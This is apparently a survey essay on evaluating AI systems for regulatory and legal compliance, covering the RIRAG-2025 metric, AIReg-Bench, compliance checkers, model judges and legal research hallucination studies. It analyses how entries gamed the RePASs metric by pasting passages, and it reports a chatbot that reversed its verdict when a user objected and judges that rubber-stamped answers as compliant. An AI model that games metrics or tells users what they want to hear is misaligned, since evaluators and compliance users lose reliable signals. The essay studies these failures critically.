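The competition, RIRAG-2025, was part of a workshop on regulatory text at COLING 2025, a conference on computational linguistics. For each of 446 hidden questions, a system had to find the ten most relevant passages and write an answer from them. RePASs then scored the answer.

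Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024), in *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*, describe three entries from Athens. For one of them, they ran the metric's own obligation classifier on the retrieved passages, pasted the resulting sentences together and submitted that as the answer. If a passage contained no obligation, they pasted all of it. They also published the leading scores with their components:

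| Entry | Support ($E$) | Contradiction ($C$) | Coverage ($OC$) | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic aiDias | .987 | .062 | .993 | .973 |
| Ocean's Eleven | .986 | .065 | .991 | .971 |
| Athens, pasted obligations | .986 | .096 | .951 | .947 |
| Human experts | .837 | .260 | 1.000 | .859 |
| Athens, refined answers | .446 | .031 | .502 | .639 |
| AICOE | .827 | .254 | .230 | .601 |
| GPT-4o baseline | .769 | .238 | .220 | .583 |
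| Athens, rewritten obligations | .375 | .110 | .423 | .562 |

The composites follow from the components. For the pasted obligations and the experts, the sums are

$$\frac{.986 - .096 + .951 + 1}{3} = .947 \qquad \frac{.837 - .260 + 1.000 + 1}{3} = .859$$

The experts covered every obligation but scored worse on support and contradiction, where copied text has an advantage because every sentence follows from itself. Their contradiction score of .260 is the worst in the table. It seems more likely that the entailment model flagged contradictions wrongly than that ADGM's own experts contradicted the rulebook this often.

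The comparison with the experts is rough. Their score comes from Gokhan and colleagues, who tested a separate set of genuine questions and used obligations supplied by the experts as the source. The competing systems answered the 446 hidden questions, and RePASs scored each answer against the passages the system had retrieved. The baseline figure also comes from outside the competition. Chasandras and colleagues label it GPT-4o, but Gokhan and colleagues name GPT-4 Turbo as their model. Gokhan and colleagues also report a baseline of only .470 on ObliQA's public test questions.

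Indic aiDias, the team with the highest score, described pasting in its own paper, *MST-R* (Malviya, Dhingra and Singh, 2024), which compared three ways of answering ObliQA questions from the passages the team's system had retrieved. Answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored .41, only .08 above the one third that an irrelevant remark would get. Pasting the passages together whole scored .947, and the pasted text still scored .801 after the team removed the marks that end sentences, which left each answer as a single unbroken line. Malviya and colleagues acknowledge that pasting "games" the metric. They probably pasted passages in the competition too, since nothing else they tried came near their score of .973.

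Less is known about Ocean's Eleven, but its three component scores are all within .003 of those of Indic aiDias, which makes copying likely but does not prove it. Chasandras and colleagues suspect that any system scoring above the human experts may be exploiting the metric.

### The same obligations in readable prose

An attempt to make the pasted answers readable got the lowest score in the table. Chasandras and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer the question using one extracted obligation at a time, with up to three tries to pass the metric's coverage test for each. They then joined the pieces into one answer. The score dropped from .947 to .562, below the baseline, even though these answers covered almost twice as many obligations as the baseline and contradicted the passages less. Most of the drop came from support, which fell from .986 to .375.

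Some of this drop may reflect worse answers. GPT-4o mini could have lost conditions or added claims of its own, and no expert checked the answers. Chasandras and colleagues instead conclude that the metric is very sensitive to style. An experiment by Malviya and colleagues gives that conclusion some support. They applied the same sentence-by-sentence method to news articles and their reference summaries, then let the entailment model see four sentences at a time instead of one. The support and contradiction scores both improved by 68%, although the summaries had not changed. Only a large entailment model could use the extra context properly. Rulebooks contain many sentences that depend on the ones around them, such as "It must keep a record of the report", so the same weakness may well affect the scoring of compliance answers.

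False contradictions are a bigger problem in court decisions. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) scored answers about Australian court decisions as well as ADGM rules. Average contradiction scores ranged from .40 to .68 for the court decisions and from .13 to .37 for the rulebooks, although the search worked better on the decisions. Judges often set out arguments they later reject, so an accurate summary of the ruling will contradict the sentences that present those arguments.

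For their third entry, the Athens team had GPT-4o write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest RePASs. They then deleted sentences with above-average contradiction scores and had GPT-4o insert missing obligations. The resulting answers were coherent and scored .639. Most of the gain came from choosing the highest-scoring answer, which raised the score from .506 to .611. Because the team used RePASs both to choose and to grade the answers, the higher score is weak evidence that the answers became more useful to a compliance officer.

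### Why the metric failed

The formula does not include the question, so if a firm asks whether it is exempt from a duty, an answer that lists the duty and never mentions the exemption can still get full marks for support. A pasted answer can be fully grounded and leave the reader to do the compliance check. Malviya and colleagues also tried a model judge that saw the question and rated whether each answer was relevant, direct and detailed. This judge reversed the formula's ranking, giving the Llama answers 3.91 on average and the pasted passages 2.82. The judge had no expert answer to compare with, and people can manipulate model judges too, so this result suggests that pasted text is a poor reply but not that Llama's answers were legally correct.

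RePASs also treats the retrieved passages as all the relevant law. The Athens search found only 69.4% of the relevant passages for the hidden questions, yet the pasted answers scored .951 for coverage. Obligations in the missed passages did not count against those answers. Irrelevant passages cause the opposite error, because an answer loses points for rightly ignoring their obligations. Deußer and colleagues filtered out weakly relevant passages partly for this reason.

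The original validation could not have revealed these problems. Gokhan and colleagues scored the experts' answers, obtained .859, and took this as a sign that RePASs "aligns well with expert judgements" and as a rough upper limit for automatic systems. A program that gave every answer .859 would have produced the same result. To test whether better answers score higher, they also needed to score worse answers, such as the experts' answers with an exception deleted or a deadline changed, or a range of answers that experts had already graded.

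### What the metric is still good for

Gokhan and colleagues had good reasons to try this approach. They had trouble finding experts even to check the dataset, let alone to write 27,869 reference answers. Overlap metrics need such references and can give misleading results about hallucination. RePASs needs only the passages, and it tests for omissions. It can identify which obligation an answer left out, as the Athens team's third system did.

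Other researchers have used the composite for decisions it cannot support. Rayo, de la Rosa and Garrido (2025), in *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts*, chose GPT-3.5 Turbo for their system because it scored .57, against .44 for GPT-4o mini and .37 for Llama 3.1. They also took the three answers with the highest RePAS as examples for the model to imitate. The one they print, about an insurer's reinsurance calculation, repeats its passage almost word for word. Choosing examples this way could teach a system to copy even if nobody intends to game the metric. *Enhancing Regulatory Compliance Through Automated Retrieval, Reranking, and Answer Generation* (2025) presents the metric as a way to "ensure comprehensive coverage of obligations", although measuring coverage does not guarantee it.

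Deußer and colleagues tested how much of the score depends on having the rules at all. They put ADGM questions to two small models, with and without retrieved passages, and in both cases used the retrieved passages for scoring:

| Model | Passages supplied | Support | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | .894 | .189 | .301 | .668 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | .883 | .081 | .169 | .657 |
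| Teuken-7B | Yes | .944 | .256 | .332 | .673 |
| Teuken-7B | No | .836 | .096 | .247 | .662 |

Without the rulebook passages, both models' composite scores fell by only .011. Deußer and colleagues read the answers and found plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out conditions and cited nothing. Vague statements rarely contradict the passages, and some sentence in the passages usually supports them. Qwen's coverage fell by .132, but its contradiction score also fell by .108, which offset most of the loss. The runs without passages included only 132 questions for Qwen and 89 for Teuken, compared with 150 for the other runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, fluent text written without the rules scored far too close to answers based on them for the composite to show that an answer is grounded.

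Deußer and colleagues advise against ranking systems by RePASs alone. They recommend reporting a baseline without passages next to any result, and they publish the three components separately because these can move in opposite directions. For example, a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen with extra training on this task scored nearly the same, at .735 and .725. The DeepSeek model covered 88% of the obligations, with support of .693 and contradiction of .365. Qwen covered only 41%, with support of .926 and contradiction of .157. A compliance officer would mainly have to check for false statements in the DeepSeek model's answers and for missing duties in Qwen's.

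## Verdicts on compliance with AI law

The systems in the Abu Dhabi competition set out what the rules require and left users to apply them. A language model can also check compliance itself, by reading a description of a product and returning a verdict. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company that develops a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of €7,500 per assessment and presents the first open test of how well language models do this job. When the test was built, no court had interpreted the Act and the technical standards meant to spell out its requirements were unfinished, so the test used experts' ratings in place of a known right answer.

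### Documents with planted violations

Companies rarely publish the technical documentation that assessors read. Marino and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, invent 120 excerpts in three stages:

1. The model described fictional systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch.
2. For each system and one article of the Act, it wrote a "compliance profile", usually a subtle way in which the system breaks that article. A third of the profiles steered towards compliance instead.
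3. It wrote the excerpt as the developer might, giving the facts without commenting on whether they were lawful.

The excerpts cover five articles, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. One excerpt describes a traffic monitor trained mostly on data from affluent districts. Outlying areas have about 35% of the roads but supply under 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimates the danger there. The developer's fixes only partly worked, so the developer warns users about the problem. Three experts rated the probability that the system complies with Article 10, on data, at 2, 3 and 3 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it 3, for much the same reasons.

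The experts found most excerpts plausible, with 276 of 360 plausibility ratings at 4 or 5. The task is still easier than a real assessment, because the model receives the text of the relevant article and doesn't have to find the rule itself. Finding the rule was the hardest task in the dangerous goods study. The instructions also ruled out violations that consist of lies or missing details in the documentation, which a real assessor has to catch.

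### How close the models came to the experts

The experts were two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student, and three of them rated each excerpt. Their agreement was .651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two graders. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts, one who rated systematically low and one who rated systematically high. Without them alpha would have been about .79, but the study kept all the ratings. On one credit-scoring excerpt the experts gave 1, 5 and 5. Models were compared with the median, in this case 5, so a model that gave a 1 would have been four points off despite agreeing with one of the experts.

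Ten models then rated the same excerpts. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Weighted kappa with the experts' median | Same rating | Higher than the experts | Lower than the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | .849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | .775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| o3 mini | .624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

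Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. Its .863 cannot be compared directly with the experts' .651 agreement with one another, which is a different coefficient and compares individuals rather than a panel's median. A fairer test is whether a model's ratings are about as close to the other experts' ratings as those of the expert it would replace. On 60 excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this test for all three experts, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two. The other seven models passed for none, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, despite their kappas above .77.

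It is less clear how much of the agreement comes from applying the law. When GPT-4o received only the article's number, without its text, its kappa fell from .775 to .654, still above o3 mini's score with the text. GPT-4o may remember much of the Act. But someone who has never read Article 10 might also give a low rating to a document that describes an unsolved problem. The experts and the models all wrote reasons for their ratings. Marino and colleagues suggest comparing these reasons, which would have helped to separate the two explanations, but they scored only the ratings.

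### Two errors with different costs

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same kappa, but GPT-4o tends to rate excerpts higher than the experts did and Claude Sonnet 4 tends to rate them lower. Of the 120 excerpts, GPT-4o rated 51 higher and six lower, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated 24 higher and 40 lower. A rating above the experts' is not always a false pass, since a 2 in place of a 1 still indicates a compliance problem. Marino and colleagues therefore also calculated F1 scores after splitting the scale into compliant (4 and 5) and non-compliant (1 to 3). The two models' scores are nearly identical, at .846 and .845, but F1 gives a false "compliant" and a false "non-compliant" the same weight.

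An invented example isolates the problem. Two checkers assess 100 documents, of which experts consider 50 compliant:

| | Checker says compliant | Checker says non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts say compliant** | A: 50, B: 40 | A: 0, B: 10 |
| **Experts say non-compliant** | A: 10, B: 0 | A: 40, B: 50 |

Checkers A and B each agree with the experts on 90 documents and have a kappa of .80. But all of A's errors are false passes, and all of B's are false fails.

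A false fail leads to a second review, a delay or an unnecessary safeguard. At worst, the company gives up a lawful product. A false pass can put a defective system into use, such as a traffic monitor that warns poorer districts too late. The people harmed by such a system had no say in the check.

False passes are also harder to notice. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 public tools, mostly questionnaires. One chatbot wrongly classed a system as prohibited, then changed its verdict to high-risk when the user objected. Few users would contest an error in their favour. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance", partly because the tools' coverage is incomplete. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on which systems are prohibited or high-risk, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to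 15, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems. A tool can therefore classify a system correctly but omit most of the resulting duties.

If a false pass costs ten times as much as a false fail, checker A's errors cost ten times as much as B's. The ratio also determines how sure a checker should be before it passes a document. Let $p$ be the probability that the document complies, $C_P$ the cost of a false pass and $C_F$ the cost of a false fail. Passing the document has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_P$ and failing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_F$, so passing is the cheaper choice only if

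$$p > \frac{C_P}{C_P + C_F}$$

At ten to one, the threshold is 10/11, or about .91. On the scale in *AIReg-Bench*, probably only a 5 ("very high probability") would meet it, although the F1 calculation also counts a 4 as compliant. The right ratio depends on the use. If a lawyer rereads every document that the model passes, a false pass does much less harm than if the model's verdict is final. A validation study should therefore report the two error rates separately. Correcting a measured pass rate for the judge's errors also requires both.

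### Disagreement as a warning

A company could also send doubtful cases to a person. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, proposes a way to find them with a panel of model judges. Her framework, govllm, checks the answers of a chatbot in use rather than documents about it. The operator chooses criteria, such as transparency or data privacy, and gives each a weight. For every criterion, a judge answers four yes-or-no questions, including whether the answer admits its limits and whether it refers the user to a professional on sensitive matters. The share of compliant replies is the criterion's score $s_i$, and the weighted sum is the judge's total. With several judges, the framework calculates how far their totals spread:

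$$S_j = \sum_i w_i\, s_{ij} \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j}\left(S_j - \bar{S}\right)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, $|J|$ is the number of judges and $\bar{S}$ is their average total. If the spread exceeds a set limit, the answer goes to a person. Most panels resolve such disagreements by voting or averaging, but Dussert treats them as a sign that the law may be unclear on the point. Separately, a model that falls below a minimum score on any criterion receives no more requests of that type.

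Dussert tested the judges on 49 question-and-answer pairs that only she had labelled. In one pair, a chatbot tells a patient that ibuprofen is safe with an anticoagulant and that it has "checked the drug interactions", an answer that fails all four transparency questions. Four small models that run on a laptop matched her yes-or-no labels between 51.5% and 71.9% of the time, where guessing would match about 50%. Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised the average over three question orders to 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for the best single judge. But she chose and scored that assignment on the same 49 cases, so some of the gain may be luck.

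Dussert acknowledges that disagreement between judges is still untested as a warning signal. One judge gave an answer a total of 0 and another gave it 1, but no lawyer examined whether the case was legally doubtful. Dussert's labelled set includes cases she considers ambiguous, so a first test would be to check whether the judges disagree more on those.

Disagreement between judges is likely to be a noisy warning signal. Reordering the same four questions lowered one judge's accuracy on data privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%, so judges can disagree even when the law is clear. They can also agree on a wrong verdict. In an early version, the small judges tended to reply "compliant" whatever the answer contained, sometimes alongside a written reason that described the violation. Asking about violations first reduced this tendency, but judges that share it will all pass a bad answer without triggering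 a warning.

The formula can also miss disagreement. If privacy and transparency have equal weights, and one judge fails an answer only on privacy while another fails it only on transparency, their totals match and the spread is zero. In everyday use, the framework sends each criterion to a single judge, so no criterion gets a second opinion.

### What 36 answers can reveal

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, did compare their model judge with people, but on a sample that could hardly reveal a false pass. Their test has 4,435 requests that conceal a legal risk under Chinese or EU law, such as a request to mark down candidates according to their previous salary band. Each comes with a list of points a good answer must include and a list of things it must not do. If an answer covers $c$ of $m$ required points and commits $v$ of $n$ prohibited acts, its score is

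$$0.6 \cdot \frac{c}{m} + 0.4 \cdot \left(1 - \frac{v}{n}\right)$$

An empty answer scores .40, because it does nothing prohibited. The printed examples on fairness and on bias share two of their three required points, which are general sentences about testing the criteria for unequal effects and about keeping human review and appeals. A model that recited this boilerplate and did nothing prohibited would score .6 × 2/3 + .4, or .80, on either example. Legal experts averaged .73 on a sample of the whole test, and the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged .79 on all of it.

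Zhang and colleagues checked the judge by comparing its scores with human scores on 36 answers. The judge's scores were .0264 higher on average, the mean absolute difference was .0486, and weighted kappa was .79. They conclude that the judge reliably approximates human evaluation.

The sample of 36 answers is large enough to rule out a big average bias on answers of this kind. Based on the published errors, the differences between judge and human have a standard deviation of about .094. The standard error of the mean is .094/√36, or .016, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.01 to .06 for the mean difference. The judge and human could still disagree regularly, even though the average differences are small. When an answer has three required points, each is worth .2, so disagreeing about one point in each of nine answers would produce a mean absolute difference of .05 across the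 sample.

Rare serious errors are another matter. Suppose the judge made none in the 36 answers. The highest error rate $q$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, solves

$$(1-q)^{36} = .05$$

and is about 8%. Over the full test, that would be some 350 wrongly scored answers per model. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of 36 would contain no such error almost half the time. Limiting the rate to 1% would take about 300 answers without a serious error.

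Even the 8% is too optimistic as an estimate of false passes. A legal expert, not a language model, wrote the 36 answers, and the experts' answers in the study's human baseline contained no prohibited content. If the 36 also contained none, the audit can't show how often the judge would miss a violation. The human scores may not come from lawyers, since language model researchers scored the experts' answers for the baseline.

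Deliberately choosing which decisions to review can improve an audit, but the choice determines which errors it can find. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested eight AI assistants on 110 questions about the AI Act, using GPT-5.4 to decide whether each answer met criteria written for that question. They then reviewed 50 of its decisions, deliberately including many where it had failed an answer or its decision had varied between runs. The reviewer agreed with all 50. However, 15 of these concerned tone, and 24 of the other 35 were clear fails, so at most 11 were passes on correctness. Even with no errors in those 11, GPT-5.4's rate of false passes could still be as high as 24%.

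The review also could not establish whether the criteria were right. One question asks whether a system that only removes duplicate records for a high-risk use is itself high-risk. The criterion requires a clear "no", and the judge gave a failing verdict 45 of 48 times, mostly because assistants answered "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference. The Act supports "not necessarily", because under Article 6(3) such a system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people.

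## Legal research tools: real citations that do not support the claim

*AIReg-Bench* gave models the text of the rule they had to apply, but lawyers usually have to find the rule themselves, confirm that it is still in force and cite it. Language models have a bad record at these tasks. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the court sanctioned lawyers who had filed citations and quotations invented by ChatGPT. Searching any legal database will expose an invented case, but a real case cited for something it does not say is harder to catch because someone has to read it and check whether it is still good law.

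### How the Stanford study coded an answer

By 2024 the two companies that dominate American legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, were selling tools that apply retrieval-augmented generation to their databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

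| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Bar exam problems, or what a court decided in a given case |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal court region must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a given opinion |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case establishing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |

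Coders read every answer and first judged its correctness. One false statement made an answer incorrect, while a true and relevant answer counted as correct even if it covered only part of the question. They then coded the correct answers for groundedness and combined the two codes into a label. The study illustrates the scheme with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

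| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, on police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not coded | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not coded | Incomplete |

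Magesh and colleagues define "grounded" more strictly than the Abu Dhabi metric, which gave full marks for support to any sentence that followed from the retrieved text. They also require the source to be law that governs the question, so an answer that faithfully summarises a case that was overruled or comes from the wrong state is a hallucination. The scheme is lenient on completeness, because an answer that omits an exception can still count as accurate.

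One of three coders graded each answer. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 of the answers and gave the same label to 41, for a kappa of .77. That kappa is for the final label, so it does not measure how consistently the coders separated grounded from misgrounded answers.

### What the tools got wrong

Magesh and colleagues tested one LexisNexis product and two from Thomson Reuters between March and May 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards, and the rates describe only the products of that spring:

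| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

All three legal research tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without a legal database. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it left many questions unanswered. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rates are about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. When the two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

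Length explains part of Westlaw's rate, since the study counts hallucinations per answer and not per claim. If errors fell evenly across the words, the share of Westlaw answers with an error would drop from 44% to

$$1 - (1 - .44)^{219/350} \approx .30$$

at the length of a Lexis+ AI answer. On this rough assumption, length accounts for more than half of the gap between the two tools.

Many of the hallucinated answers had working links to real documents. Lexis+ AI described as good law a California ruling that had allowed certain car searches, and cited the later decision that overturned it. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it gave a real case that another judge had decided. Legal authority that did not apply to the question contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 23% of those from Westlaw. Westlaw more often found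 a relevant case and described it incorrectly. One of its answers presented a court as recognising the property rights of players in an online game, when the court was only describing what the defendant had announced.

Magesh and colleagues graded by hand because of these errors. They judged that language models could not reliably separate what a court decides from what it mentions in passing. A program that compares the answer only with the cited text would also miss flaws that lie outside that text, such as a later case that overruled the cited one.

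### The vendors' objections

The only Thomson Reuters tool in the first version of the study was Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on in-house practice guides instead of cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics called the comparison with other tools unfair for this reason. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* quotes a Thomson Reuters spokesperson as saying that Westlaw's tool was the right one for researching cases and statutes. The company had refused the researchers access to that tool three times, and granted it after the first version came out. The Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

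Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, then objected that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw from customers. Accuracy was about 90% in the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each result and a third settled disagreements.

Magesh and colleagues respond that they wanted to test the advertised claim that searching a database had solved hallucination, not to estimate the error rate in everyday use. Estimating that rate would require knowing what customers ask, which only the vendors know. Their results also count against the idea that odd questions caused the errors. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, which are the oddest, but hallucinated often on general legal research.

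The figures of 90% and 42% could both be right. Dahn's post does not list the questions or define accuracy. Thomson Reuters might count a correct answer without a citation as accurate, while Magesh and colleagues would code it as incomplete.

### Legal warrant

"Misgrounded" covers several different faults, from a case that says the opposite to one that a higher court has overruled. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose to check them separately. They consider a claim $c$, an authority $a$ and a legal context $k$, which records such things as the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. The authority warrants the claim only if it

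1. exists,
2. applies in that context,
3. is current on that date,
4. has the status the answer gives it, so that a dissent, for example, does not appear as binding law, and
5. supports the proposition.

The check covers only consequential claims, meaning those that could change what the user does if they turned out to be false.

In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The faulty answer is yes, with a citation to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who reads the answer on day 35 might give up an appeal they could still file.

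| Check | Verdict on the faulty answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Pass | Rule 4(a)(1)(A) is real |
| The source is relevant, as in the benchmark LegalHalBench | Pass | It concerns deadlines for civil appeals |
| The sentence matches its citation, as in the benchmark CitaLaw | Pass or partial pass | The rule does say 30 days |
| The authority warrants the claim | Fail | The rule does not apply to a case against a federal agency |

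The Stanford coding scheme would also fail this answer, because the deadline is wrong. The example is therefore a good argument against simple citation checks, but it does not show that checking warrant would find errors an expert grader would miss.

### Does warrant add information?

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels in a small pilot. They wrote six prompts, most of them with a trap such as an overruled precedent or a missing jurisdiction. For each they wrote three answers by hand: a default answer, a blanket refusal, and a careful answer that goes only as far as the law supports. The resulting 18 answers contain 42 pairs of claim and authority. Since no language model wrote any of them, the pilot cannot show how often models make these errors. It can show whether the labels separate good answers from bad ones:

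| Check | Answers that pass, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Source exists and is relevant | 18 |
| Source supports the sentence at least partly | 16 |
| Source fully supports the sentence | 13 |
| Authority warrants the claim | 13 |
| Response suits the question | 7 |

The same 13 answers pass both the full-support check and the warrant check. When whole answers are scored, checking warrant therefore adds nothing to a strict check of whether the source supports the sentence. It improves only on a lenient check that accepts partial support.

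The last row is a separate score that Taranukhin and Shwartz call response policy. It rates whether the system was right to answer, narrow the question, ask for facts, warn, correct a false premise or abstain. The six refusals also fail on this score: they contain no unsupported claim but do not help the user.

Under the older Stanford labels, the answers would probably fall into nearly the same groups, with the five bad defaults counted as hallucinated and the six refusals as incomplete. The clearest exception is the careful answer to a tenant who asks about the deadline for a claim because the landlord will not repair the heating. It asks where the tenant lives before giving a deadline. This would probably count as incomplete under the Stanford scheme, although it is the best available response and Taranukhin and Shwartz give it full credit.

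Warrant may be more useful for diagnosing a tool's faults than for scoring the tool. If a tool keeps citing repealed rules, its developer should fix how the search handles dates. If it finds the right rule but overstates it, the fault is in the writing step. A single hallucination rate does not distinguish between these faults.

Diagnosing an error requires annotators to agree on what went wrong, but the pilot had only one annotator and could not test this. One of its prompts suggests that agreement may be hard to reach. The user asks whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still governs abortion restrictions, and the default answer is yes, although the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. At least two of the seven support labels that Taranukhin and Shwartz define fit this answer. "Out of scope" covers sources that no longer apply, and their example of "contradiction"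 is a standard that current law rejects. The pilot's annotator marked the answer as partly supported. Two careful annotators could therefore agree that the answer fails but disagree about why.

Taranukhin and Shwartz expect annotators to agree well on whether a source exists, but less well on indirect support and procedural stage. They propose a follow-up study with 20 to 50 prompts, answers from real systems and two annotators. They accept that their argument would be weaker if warrant rarely changed a verdict.

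### Legal Research Bench

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that search for the law themselves. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions on US law, which took about four hours of work per question. In one, a Virginia haulage firm leases refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The trailers break down, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the firm wants to stop paying, although the lease calls its payments "absolute and unconditional".

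For each question the attorneys wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria, 9.4 on average, that a correct answer must meet. A model's answer passes only if it meets all of them and also survives a source check, in which every cited link must work and lead to the authority it names. The 13 models, all released between February and June 2026, could search the web and a case-law database for up to three hours per question. Five of them show the range:

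| Model | Fully correct, with search | Share of points, with search | Fully correct, without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85% of the available points, but fewer than half of its answers were fully right. Across all models, about 41% of the failed answers missed a criterion with the highest weight, the level that includes the central legal conclusion.

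The pass rate also depends on how many criteria the attorneys split an answer into. Models passed 41.8% of the time on questions with six criteria or fewer and 15.2% on those with 13 or more. Models also did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, passing 20.4% of these and 29.9% of the others. The number of criteria does not explain this gap, because the questions that required reconciling authorities had slightly fewer criteria.

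In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every criterion but failed the source check. Since 27.2% of runs passed overall, about one in seven of the answers that met all the criteria failed because of their citations. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 met all 12 criteria without citing any authority, so grading on the criteria alone would have passed an answer that a lawyer could not verify.

The source check is still much weaker than a test of warrant. It establishes that a citation leads to the right document, and the criteria cover the authorities and conclusions that the attorneys required. Neither detects an extra claim whose citation is real but does not support it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers have plenty of room for such claims, since they average about 2,320 words and the attorneys' reference answers average 536. A good way to test the warrant proposal would be for two attorneys to independently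 label whether the claims in answers that have already passed are warranted. If they found few failures, testing for warrant would add little to a well-made list of criteria.

### The judge and the attorneys

A model judge, GPT-5.4, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To choose it, Drozdov and colleagues had three candidate judges and three attorneys grade 341 criteria from 45 answers to 15 questions. The judges' kappas with the attorneys' majority verdict were .71 to .73, while the attorneys' kappa was .64. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that all three judges meet or exceed the human baseline.

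The two figures are not directly comparable. The study's results table lists the attorneys' figure as the average agreement between pairs of attorneys, although one passage describes it as agreement with the majority, like the other figure. The majority view of three attorneys is a steadier standard than one attorney's judgment, just as the panel of law professors was steadier than a single professor.

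The raw agreement rates show how much this matters. They are 87.4% for GPT-5.4 with the majority and 83.4% for the attorneys in pairs. Suppose that all three attorneys graded every criterion and were unanimous on a share $u$ of them. On those, all three pairs agree. On the rest, the attorneys split two to one and only one pair in three agrees, so

$$u + \frac{1-u}{3} = .834 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \approx .75$$

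Each attorney sides with the majority on every unanimous criterion and, on average, on two thirds of the others:

$$u + \frac{2}{3}(1-u) \approx .92$$

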